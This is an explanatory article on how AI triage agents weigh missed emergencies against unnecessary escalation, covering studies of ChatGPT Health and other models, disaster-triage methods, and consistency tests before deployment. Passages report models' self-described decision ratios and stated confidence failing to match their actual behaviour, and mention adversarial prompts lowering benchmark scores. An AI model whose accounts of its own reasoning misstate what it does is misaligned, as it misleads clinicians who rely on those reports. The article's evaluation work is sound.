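The cost ratio, r, expresses that judgement as a number. Suppose an unnecessary escalation does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does r units, and let p be the probability that the person has an emergency. If the agent escalates, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is 1 − p. If it does not, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected harm is rp. Escalating does less harm on average when 1 − p is smaller than rp, which is the same as:

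p > 1/(1 + r)

| Cost ratio r | Escalate when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

At 12%, the man stays at home if the ratio is 5 and goes to hospital if it is 10. Two doctors who agree on the 12% could therefore give him opposite advice if they use different ratios.

A ratio of 10 means that ten unnecessary visits are as bad as one missed emergency, and clinicians can discuss whether that is right. The argument for a high ratio is that a wasted evening is trivial compared with a death, but unnecessary visitors to a full department also delay people who are seriously ill, which is a reason to choose a lower one. Yamin and colleagues accept that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ratios. Even a ratio below 1 could suit a lone medic who would have to leave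 a bleeding patient to check on somebody else.

A single ratio also treats every missed emergency as equally harmful. An agent that deals with both heart attacks and broken wrists needs a higher ratio for the heart attacks.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

A language model's advice implies some ratio even when nobody has stated one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported the failure that Yamin and colleagues reanalysed. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had offered a misleading opinion, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance. They sent the resulting 960 messages to ChatGPT Health in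 January 2026, within days of its launch. For each message, the service had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 answers covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed no emergencies in a further 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop. In some asthma answers, it mentioned the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood but discounted it because the patient could still speak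 in full sentences.

The service also ranked people too high. Of the 128 people who could safely have stayed at home, it advised 83 to see a doctor, though it sent none to the emergency department. A service that simply put doctors' time above patients' safety would not have advised those visits. Its answers seem to have shifted towards the middle of the scale, which no single weighting of the two kinds of error explains.

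Other errors look like inconsistency. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the service missed ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 answers when the message included the blood tests that confirmed it, and in none of 16 when the message left them out. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers, but in none when the message also included normal test results. In borderline cases, the share of answers that shifted to a different level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the message included misleading opinions from friends or family.

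OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related objection by giving the same cases to six other models in several formats. With the original prompt, the models ranked 17% of the emergencies too low. They ranked 50% too low when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer those messages with one letter.

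All the free-text "misses" were one level too low. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a quick check of blood sugar or ketones came back high. The two language models that graded the answers classed this as "within 24 to 48 hours". The doctor who audited the grading did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department at once. The original miss rate of 52% (33 of 64) is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often the service endangers people, although the asthma answers are still worrying. Newer models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, out of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, the number ranked too low was 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

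### Recovering the ratio behind a model's choices

Yamin and colleagues reduced the ChatGPT Health cases to one question, whether the patient needs the emergency department now. Their main set has 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. It leaves out 384 cases in which the doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant the emergency department. A wider set of 1,248 adds these and 288 textbook cases, and 640 of its cases count as emergencies.

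Each model gave its probability and its yes-or-no decision in separate conversations, and the question about probability did not mention how bad each error would be. Comparing the two answers gives the model's threshold t, which is 0.25 if it says yes to nearly everyone it rates above 25% and no to nearly everyone below. Rearranging the formula gives r = (1 − t)/t = 3, so the model behaves as if a missed emergency were three times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Real decisions don't split this cleanly at one probability, so the researchers fitted a statistical curve to find the threshold that best reproduced them. The resulting rule generally matched 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

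This procedure can be used without knowing the correct answers, because it compares a model's decisions only with the model's own estimates. A hospital could use it on cases its doctors disagree about.

On the main set, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The other model families caught 94% to 100% and sent 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to weighting, but the answer choices may explain part of it. ChatGPT Health could choose "within 24 to 48 hours", while the other models had to answer yes or no, and a model that would have picked the middle option might answer yes without it.

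When the researchers stated no priority, the ratios they recovered ranged from moderate to strong weighting towards safety. The ratios differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. Reasoning here is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A hospital that installs an update or changes the reasoning setting may therefore change its triage policy without anyone deciding to.

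Asking a model for its ratio is a poor substitute for measuring it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models diagnosis problems and let them decline to decide. With high reasoning, the ratios GPT-5 reported predicted 58% of its decisions, while ratios inferred from its behaviour predicted 75%. With minimal reasoning, the figures were 24% and 82%. All four models are now old, but a designer has no reason to trust a newer model's description of itself without running the same comparison.

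### Telling a model which ratio to use

Designers can also state the ratio. Yamin and colleagues told the models in plain words how much more or less serious a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and recovered the ratio each model then applied. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each:

- GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely when they could reason first. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
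- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every setting, but by less than the researchers asked, especially at the extremes.
- GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with none hardly moved.

On the wider set of cases, telling GPT-5-mini to use a ratio of 5 or 10 raised the share of emergencies it caught by about 30%, with only slightly more unnecessary referrals. Stating the probability threshold instead of the ratio gave similar results.

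In the diagnosis problems, stating a ratio moved GPT-5's behaviour in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found more basic faults in small models, which a robot might run on its own hardware. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, they tested six of them on cases from 20 fields such as medicine and finance. Before extra training, the models often acted against the probability they had just stated, and changed that probability when only how bad each mistake would be had changed. Training on worked examples of decisions reduced both faults, including in fields left out of the training.

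The same researchers then replaced one or both costs in some cases with irrelevant text. They trained one model to name the missing cost and decline to decide, and a second to decide the cases that stated both costs. For five of the six base models, this pair gave the most accurate results overall. In an office, a triage agent with no stated cost ratio might also name what is missing and decline to decide, but it can hardly decline when someone is bleeding. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues would let it apply a clearly stated default that favours safety.

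It may be more reliable to ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold in ordinary code. This still requires local testing, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, which did not match how often emergencies occurred. Suppose a quarter of the patients whom a model rates at 10% turn out to have emergencies. With a ratio of 5, the formula sets the threshold at 17%, so the system would leave all these patients at home, although their true risk is 25%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and pick the threshold that does the least harm at their chosen ratio. The hospital would have to repeat this as its patients or the model change.

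### Gain per minute of help

So far, escalating one person has carried the same penalty however long the help takes. But a medic or robot at a disaster scene has limited time, and helping one casualty leaves less of it for the others. A natural measure is the gain in survival per minute, which is a casualty's chance of surviving with help minus their chance without it, divided by the minutes the help takes. The table shows three invented casualties.

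| Casualty | Minutes needed | Gain in chance of survival | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| B | 10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the medic has 10 minutes and ranks by gain per minute, she treats A first. B doesn't fit into the remaining 8 minutes, so she treats C, for a total gain of 0.35. Treating B alone would have gained 0.60. With 12 minutes, she could treat A and B for a gain of 0.90, and ranking by gain per minute would have been right.

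The rule fails at 10 minutes because treatments can't be divided. Eight minutes of a ten-minute operation may do B no good. When there are many short treatments and plenty of time, little time is wasted and the rule comes close to the best result. When time is short and one treatment would fill most of it, the agent should compare whole combinations of casualties to treat. A computer can do this easily, since ten casualties allow only 1,024 combinations.

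A medic without a computer can use a shortcut. She works down the list until someone doesn't fit, then compares the total gain so far with the gain from treating that person alone, and chooses the larger. As long as each treatment would fit by itself, this always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Here she compares 0.30 for A with 0.60 for B and picks B.

The numbers are based on A and B being equally able to wait. If 12 minutes are available but A will die in 5, the medic must start with A. If A is stable but B will die without immediate treatment, the medic should start with B. The useful measure is therefore how much of the gain from treating a person would be lost if that person waited. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines the loss from delay as the difference in the probability of death between acting at one time and acting later.

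### The Sacco Triage Method

The Sacco Triage Method builds this measure into a protocol. In Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009), *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, the responder gives a casualty 0 to 4 points each for breathing rate, pulse and best response to a command or to pain, for a total of 0 to 12, where higher is better. The researchers used trauma records from Pennsylvania to estimate the chance of survival at each score. The records could not show how untreated people would get worse, so eleven trauma care experts estimated this for every half-hour, saw one another's anonymous estimates, and revised their own.

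For gunshot and similar wounds, the estimates for the first half-hour include these:

| Score now | Chance of survival now | Score after 30 minutes | Chance then | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 8 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

If the hospital is close by, the patient who scores 7 should go first, because that patient would lose the most by waiting. In their comparison with START, Navin and colleagues classify scores of 2 to 4 as red and 6 to 8 as yellow. Under START, the patient who scores 4 would therefore go first, which would preserve a 0.09 chance of survival at the expense of a 0.31 chance.

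When run on a computer, the method also accounts for how many ambulances will arrive in each half-hour. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, calculates how many patients with each score should leave in each period to maximise the expected number of survivors. The calculation takes seconds, so an agent could repeat it whenever another ambulance became available. Responders without a computer use a printed list that ranks the scores by priority for each half-hour.

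In the first of 18 simulations, with 60 casualties, START would save between 10.5 and 12.2 people on average, depending on the order within each colour. The Sacco method would save 17.0. Over all the simulations, it saved at least 22% more people than START did with the best order. But the Sacco method is designed to maximise expected survivors under the same survival and deterioration estimates that the researchers used to score both methods, so START could not have scored higher. The researchers also all worked for one company, ThinkSharp. If the experts were wrong about how quickly a patient who scores 7 gets worse, the real advantage could be much smaller.

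Responders may also resist the Sacco method. In a field exercise described in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, they scored 91.7% of casualties correctly with it and 71.0% with START, but they still preferred START, which they wrongly believed to be faster and more accurate. A simpler alternative, ReSTART, keeps START's colours but takes account of how scarce transport is when deciding which colour goes first. In simulations, *ReSTART* (2014) also found more expected survivors with ReSTART than with START, and the advantage held up fairly well when the assumptions changed.

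All these methods can leave the sickest people waiting, so someone who accepts the rule of rescue will object to them no matter how accurate the estimates of deterioration become.

### When to stop examining and act

Another check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. Suppose missing an emergency is 5 times as bad as wrongly prioritizing someone, so the probability threshold for prioritizing a person is 0.17. Suppose also that a quick check detects 80% of emergencies but wrongly flags 10% of other people.

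- **A patient at 12%.** Without the check, the agent would leave him at home, with an expected harm of 0.60 (5 × 0.12). A worrying result would raise his probability to 52%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 3%, so the agent would follow the result either way. The expected harm falls to about 0.21. The check is worth making unless the delay, to him and to everyone else waiting, does more than 0.39 units of harm.
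- **A patient at 60%.** Even a reassuring result would leave her at 25%, still above the threshold. The check cannot change what the agent should do, so it should escalate at once.

The agent can decide whether to hand the case to a human in the same way. Suppose the ratio is 10, and asking a nurse does half as much harm as an unnecessary escalation but always gives the right answer. Escalating without asking has an expected harm of 1 − p, which is more than 0.5 when p is below 0.5. Doing nothing has an expected harm of 10p, which is more than 0.5 when p is above 0.05. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.05 and 0.5, and decide alone otherwise. As the nurse gets busier, asking does more harm and the range shrinks.

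The free-text answers about ketoacidosis fit this reasoning better than their grades suggest. A test for ketones takes minutes and could settle the decision. The advice also told patients to go to the emergency department if they could not check. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the model did not know. Such conditional advice is sound only if the patient can find out quickly and the model then uses the answer, which some models fail to do.

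*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) notes that in many urgent situations, further evidence about how a problem is developing is irrelevant or arrives too late. The agent then has to choose the action with the best expected result given the information it already has.

A model's stated confidence is a bad signal for when to stop checking an answer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they ranked an emergency too low.

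### When to rank people again

A ranking goes out of date as patients get worse and help arrives. When the journey to hospital takes 90 minutes, the Sacco rules for gunshot and similar wounds give priority in the first half-hour to patients who first scored 5 to 7. By the third half-hour, priority passes to those who first scored 8 or 9, because the others have probably become too ill to save. This timetable is for responders who have no time to re-examine everyone. An agent with working sensors should instead re-rank people whenever a reading changes, someone new arrives, or the number of helpers or ambulances changes.

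After ranking patients again, the medic may still stay with the same one. Suppose she is 7 minutes into B's ten-minute treatment when another casualty arrives who needs 2 minutes for a gain of 0.30. At the start, the gain from treating B was 0.06 per minute. Now only 3 minutes remain and the whole gain of 0.60 is still to come, so it is 0.20 per minute, compared with 0.15 for the newcomer. She should finish treating B unless the newcomer will die within 3 minutes and B can safely wait. An agent that still used B's original figure would switch too early and waste the 7 minutes.

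In intensive care, the interval between rankings is days. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* estimates what would have happened to 225 patients in a COVID-19 outbreak if doctors had ranked them on admission and again around day 10. Withholding or withdrawing care from the lowest group would have led to 32 more deaths, but freeing those beds would have saved 60 other people, a net gain of 28 lives. The estimate compares two rounds of triage with none, so the benefit of the second round alone is unknown.

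### When a model has less time to reason

An agent that must answer in seconds may have to skip the reasoning that language models otherwise write before they answer. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, skipping it did surprisingly little harm to the models' ability to judge who was sicker. On the main set, all 18 configurations, including those with reasoning turned off, scored at least 0.95 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. But without reasoning, some models lost the ability to follow a stated cost ratio. A hospital that switched such a model to a faster setting might find that it identified emergencies as well as before but no longer followed the hospital's instructions about them.

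Applying the threshold in code avoids much of this problem, because the model then only has to supply a probability. However, the weaker configurations gave probabilities in a narrow range, so a threshold that works at one reasoning setting may be wrong at another. The designer should choose the threshold at the setting the agent will use in the field.

More reasoning is not always better either. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a long instruction to think like a frontline clinician, it ranked 86.7% of cases acceptably without extended reasoning and 81.7% with it. The drop came mostly from sending more people to urgent care than necessary. They ran this comparison only once and treat the result as a hypothesis. If it holds up, a robot that reasons longer at a crowded scene could both delay help and send ambulances to people who could have waited.

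## Testing whether an agent sorts people correctly and consistently

A new model, a faster setting or a longer instruction can change how an agent ranks people, and its designer can only find out by testing. Tests with an answer key are the easiest to run.

### The TRIAGE benchmark

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) is an early example. It uses 87 short cases from training materials for START and JumpSTART, 54 about adults and 33 about children. The model reads that a bomb has exploded at a football stadium and assigns each casualty to one of four groups: minor, delayed, immediate, or expectant and deceased. Kirch and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All except Mistral 7B, a small open model, consistently scored above the 25% expected from random guessing.

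Kirch and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. An over-caring error gives a casualty more resources than the answer key does, and an under-caring error gives fewer. The four closed models mostly over-cared and the two open models mostly under-cared. The researchers consider under-caring more serious because it neglects someone in need, and they conclude that the closed models tend to make better ethical choices. This is reasonable for a single casualty, but over-caring for one casualty in a disaster harms the others, so it is weak evidence of good values.

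They also put a moral reminder before the cases, based either on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone, or on deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Similar reminders had improved models' behaviour in an earlier test based on fictional stories, but here none reliably helped. The utilitarian reminder lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral, and the deontological one lowered those of GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku. The utilitarian reminder may have hurt because models score points by applying the START chart's cutoffs, and a model that reasons about the greatest good may depart from them, even though START is itself meant to save as many people as possible.

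Adversarial prompts, which are written to push a model into behaving badly, also lowered scores, though usually not to the level of guessing. They changed the models' ranking too, so the best model with a friendly prompt may not be the best with an adversarial one.

### What a high score shows

In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) gave the 54 adult cases to a similar set of models. GPT-4 got 72% right and Claude Opus 4, the newest of the six, got 66%. The researchers also had a language model write 2,000 new START cases, and a program checked that the breathing, pulse and responses in each case led to the intended colour. On new cases with the same mix of colours, Claude Opus 4 got 92% and GPT-4 got 85%. Much stronger models have appeared since.

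The gap between 66% and 92% probably comes more from the cases than from the model. In one of the original cases, a man arrives on a stretcher, and the ambulance crew has not noticed that he stopped breathing. He is in the expectant and deceased group in the answer key, but the case doesn't include whether anyone has opened his airway, which START requires before a responder tags someone black. In another, a drunk man with a visibly deformed arm shouts that it hurts, and he is minor in the key. The prompt describes how long each group can wait but does not give START's steps, so a model could sensibly put a broken arm in the delayed group, and a responder using SALT might well do the same.

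A model can lose marks for sound judgement, and it can get full marks without using judgement at all, because START's designers made the value choices when they wrote the chart and a few lines of ordinary code can follow it. Kirch and colleagues would reply that their test makes a model choose an action, which may include leaving someone to die, instead of just talking about ethics. They also point out that the correct answers come from professional training rather than the opinions of paid annotators. These points give good reason to worry if a model scores low after being given the START steps, because it may not follow rules in the field either. A high score shows that the model can apply the rules, but not what it would do in cases they don't cover.

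*ALLMTS* (2026) illustrates how much triage accuracy depends on the protocol. The researchers tested models on notes from telephone triage, where a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. A model asked directly got 47% right. When a model selected the guideline that nurses would use and answered the questions in it, accuracy rose to 95%, with no change to the model's values.

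### What a single score can hide

Only three of the 54 adult cases in TRIAGE are in the black triage category, so a model could get all three wrong and still score 94%. When Hagiwara and colleagues gave the four colours equal shares, GPT-3.5's score fell from 85% to 78%. Scores also vary more on small tests. Between different sets of 12 cases, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3 points for sets of 200.

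Machine-written cases make large tests affordable, but models may rank differently on them than on cases written by experts. Hagiwara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the six models' scores on the two kinds of case. The correlation falls to about 0.55 without Mistral 7B, which did badly on both.

A safety score can also be misleading if it counts only explicit mistakes, because an agent that never gives a usable answer will pass. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tested six models on fever cases from Nigerian primary care. All six got a safety score of 100%, because none of them told any of the 100 patients who needed urgent referral to stay for local treatment. But one of them, GPT OSS 20B, was marked correct on only 0.5% of the cases, because the scoring program could not read its answers.

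Plain accuracy treats an error of one level the same as an error of several. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common alternative, is 1 for perfect agreement with the answer key and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each error by the square of the number of levels it is off by, so ranking a level 1 patient at level 3 counts four times as heavily as ranking them at level 2. But it penalises overrating and underrating urgency equally. A tester who thinks missed emergencies are worse should report the two kinds of error separately.

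Scores on this scale depend heavily on the test material. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a weighted kappa of 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5 on 150 answers about breathing problems. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven older models with the triage levels doctors had given 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and the best model reached about 0.47. The newer model is probably better, but doctors' live decisions are also less consistent than answers researchers fix in advance, and they include the doctors' mistakes.

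### When the evidence arrives in stages

Most written cases include only the relevant facts, whereas a triage nurse has to collect them in conversation and decide when she knows enough.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models assign ESI levels to 425 patients, first from complete hospital records and then from nurse-patient conversations that language models had written from such records. The researchers asked for a level at five points in each conversation, starting after four turns, once the patient had given the main complaint, and finishing at the end. The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa.

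| Model | Complete record | After the first four turns | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Although the models had seen the vital signs and medical history by the end, none did reliably better then than after four turns, and the two Qwen models did reliably worse. Letting the models reason before answering mostly did not help. Every model ranked many level 1 patients too low, and the answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. Having several models vote would not fix this, because they agreed with one another more than with the answer key.

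To find out which facts the models were using, the researchers deleted parts of the conversations. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. Deleting the opening complaint reduced agreement by up to 0.21 at the first stop, and moving it to the end of the conversation restored the original score there. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the complaint, meaning they settle on a first impression and adjust it too little. But in their data, by the end of the conversation, deleting the complaint reduced agreement by only 0.01 to 0.09. The later turns must therefore contain much of the same information. "Anchoring" may be too strong a word for some of the models, though there is better evidence that the models fail to gain from new facts.

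The models detected the new facts. Claude and GPT each identified an average of 3.8 danger signs in the later turns of level 1 conversations and 1.8 in those of level 5 conversations. But in the four open models, whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the typical probability of the correct level fell to between one-sixth and one-half of its starting value as the conversation went on.

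In a further test, the models chose when to commit to a level. Most committed a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation, while three emergency clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians reached a kappa of 0.89 to 0.94 and the best model reached 0.30. The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, and three others might score lower, but they suggest that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level.

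The models did better on 50 conversations that two clinicians wrote, scoring 0.42 to 0.64 after four turns, though again none reliably improved by the end. Artificial dialogue may therefore explain part of the poor performance. The use of transcripts instead of audio is unlikely to be the cause, since *TriageSim* (2026), the source of most of the artificial conversations, found similar agreement when models listened to audio.

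Asking for a missing fact is a separate skill from using it. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on reports of patient-safety incidents, which staff also have to sort by priority. In smaller and open models, the ability to seek missing information or decline to answer fell off much faster than accuracy. Tests should therefore include cases where the right response is to ask a question.

### Giving the same case twice

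If an agent gives the same casualty a red tag once and a yellow tag the next time, at least one tag must be wrong, and a tester can detect the error without an answer key. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) applied a method that factories use to check measuring instruments. They paired each of 391 simulated casualties with each of nine prompts written by doctors, and gave every pair to GPT-4 ten times.

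The model gave the same colour all ten times in only 49.3% of the combinations. It gave the same colour across all prompts and repeats for only 27 of the 391 casualties. Its accuracy averaged 64%, ranging from 47% to 72% depending on the prompt. People using START average about 73%, according to a review the researchers cite.

The prompt with the most consistent answers had the second-lowest accuracy, at 54%. An agent that labels everyone red is perfectly consistent, so a designer who tuned the prompt only for consistency could make the triage worse.

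Under factory guidelines, an instrument is acceptable for general use if it and its operators cause less than 10% of the variation in the results, and for low-risk use if they cause 10% to 30%. In this study, the model and its prompts caused about 18% of the variation. Disaster triage is not a low-risk use, so GPT-4 failed by this standard. The tests date from September 2023, and newer models may be much more consistent.

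Testers should count how many individual answers change between runs, as well as comparing totals, because individual answers can change even when the totals barely do. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) ran each of its systems three times on the same messages, and the share of emergencies they caught varied only between 86.1% and 87.0%. Even so, a system could miss 13% of emergencies in every run and miss different women each time.

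### Circular choices

An agent can also contradict itself when it ranks a whole group. Language models are unreliable at sorting a long list all at once, because the result can depend on the list's length and the order in which people appear. Pokharel and colleagues instead ask the model to choose between two people at a time, then use a separate calculation to combine the choices into a ranking.

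These pairwise choices can form a circle. If the agent puts A before B, B before C, and C before A, no ranking of the three can respect all its choices. Such a trio is called a circular triad. Suppose an agent compares every pair among five patients in a waiting room:

| Patient | Goes before | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| B | C, D | 2 |
| C | D, E | 2 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | B | 1 |

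The tester can count the circular triads from the wins alone. In a trio without a circle, exactly one person goes before both of the others. So each pair of people whom the same patient beats corresponds to one consistent trio. A patient with s wins beats s(s − 1)/2 such pairs, which makes 6 for A, 1 each for B and C, and none for D and E. Five people form 10 trios, of which 8 are consistent and 2 are circular:

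T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2 = 10 − 8 = 2

The circles are B, C, E and B, D, E.

The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares this count with the largest possible one. For n people, the maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even, which gives 5 for five people:

ζ = 1 − T/T<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6

A coefficient of 1 means no circles, and 0 means as many as possible.

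Only first place is settled in this example, because the agent chose A over everyone else. B and C tie on wins, as do D and E. Both circles include the choice of E over B. If that choice was a mistake, reversing it gives the order A, B, C, D, E with no contradictions. Otherwise, E has a claim to go ahead of the person in second place. The tester should ask the agent to choose between E and B again before relying on anything below first place.

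A coefficient of 0.6 is also weak evidence of consistency when there are only five patients, because an agent that flipped a coin for every pair would score 0.6 or higher 47% of the time. Each trio would have a one in four chance of being circular, and the coefficient would average 0.5. With 30 patients, coin flips would average only about 0.09, so a larger group gives a much more informative test.

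The inconsistency rate, r, makes groups of different sizes easier to compare. It is the number of circular triads divided by the number of trios, which here is 2/10, or 0.2. In a large group, the coefficient is close to 1 − 4r.

When three people need help about equally urgently, an agent that has to choose between them may go round in a circle because there is no right order, and a lottery would settle the matter. If a circle contains someone in cardiac arrest and someone with a sprained wrist, the agent has put the person with the sprained wrist ahead of the person in cardiac arrest, either directly or through a chain of choices. The coefficient counts both circles equally even though the second matters more, so the tester has to check who is in each circle.

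Models' choices can depend on which person comes first in the prompt, which can also produce circular rankings. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) accounts for this by adding a term for the order to its statistical model of choices. A simpler check is to ask about each pair in both orders and count how often the answer changes.

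### Kendall's tau between repeated rankings

The coefficient measures contradictions within one run. Pokharel and colleagues compare the rankings from two runs using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

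Suppose the first run ranks five patients A, B, C, D, E and the second ranks them A, E, B, C, D. The runs disagree on three of the ten pairs, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If the second run had instead given B, A, C, D, E, the runs would disagree on one pair, and tau would be 0.8. But if only one bed is free, switching A and B is the worse inconsistency, because a different patient gets the bed. Tau weights every pair equally, so a tester should also record how often the people at the top change.

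Neither measure can replace the other. An agent could shuffle the patients at random before each run and answer every question from the shuffled list. It would never contradict itself within a run, so its coefficient would be 1, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. Another agent could make the same circular choices in every run, and so produce the same ranking each time from contradictory judgements. An agent that was biased in a perfectly consistent way would also get a perfect score on both measures.

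### Three small models on housing and emergency cases

Pokharel and colleagues applied both measures to three small open models that an organisation can run on its own hardware, which matters when the records are sensitive. The models compared pairs of homeless people who had applied for housing in St. Louis and, separately, pairs drawn from 500 visits to a Boston emergency department. Each run used a random 40% of the pairs to limit the work. The table gives the coefficient of consistency, averaged over two runs, followed by tau between the two rankings.

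| Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people seeking housing | 0.917; 0.923 | 0.851; 0.887 | 0.839; 0.925 |
| 698 families seeking housing | 0.867; 0.880 | 0.815; 0.885 | 0.793; 0.930 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900; 0.895 | 0.839; 0.896 | 0.819; 0.897 |

Llama contradicted itself least, and Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. The same was true for a fourth set of 325 single adults seeking housing. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model on one measure alone can mislead. The results for families support this well, because Qwen had the lowest coefficient and clearly the highest tau. The results for emergency patients hardly support it, because the three tau values differ by only about 0.002, which is too little to separate the models on two runs.

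Even scores this high allow for many errors. For the emergency patients, a coefficient of 0.900 means about one trio in 40 was circular. A tau of 0.895 means about 5% of pairs changed order between runs, which is roughly 6,500 pairs among 500 patients.

The inconsistency rate stayed about the same as the groups grew. A standard model of choice predicts that it would fall, because an agent that mostly confused people of similar urgency would rarely contradict itself in a large group, where most people are far apart in the ranking. The steady rate suggests that the models also contradicted themselves about people whose needs differed a lot. It also means that a trial covering all 435 pairs in a group of 30 can estimate the rate for a group of hundreds.

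Unlike the coefficient, tau also depends on how many pairs the agent compares. In a simulation with 30 people and choices of constant quality, tau rose from about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs to 1 when both runs used all of them. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more comparisons when the coefficient is high but tau is low, and distrusting the model's choices when the coefficient is low. Their first recommendation would fail with the agent that shuffles its list, but asking about some of the same pairs in both runs would reveal the shuffling.

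Models also sometimes named one person in the required format and then gave reasons for helping the other. The researchers used a second language model to extract the final decision. A tester could instead count such answers as failures, because a nurse might act on the explanation while the software acted on the name.

### A procedure for testing before deployment

The tests below suit an agent that sorts people into categories and then ranks them. "Critical" means the local protocol puts the person in its most urgent category. The limits are judgement calls, and a hospital or rescue service should set its own before it sees any results.

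| Test | What to run | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 300 critical cases and at least 50 from every other category, labelled under the local protocol | The agent misses more critical cases than trained staff do, or puts any in the least urgent category |
| Repeats | Every case ten times with the wording in use, then with five other wordings | A critical case falls to a non-urgent category in any run |
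| Staged evidence | 50 cases in five steps, with the decisive fact early in some and late in others | A late danger sign often fails to raise the person's category |
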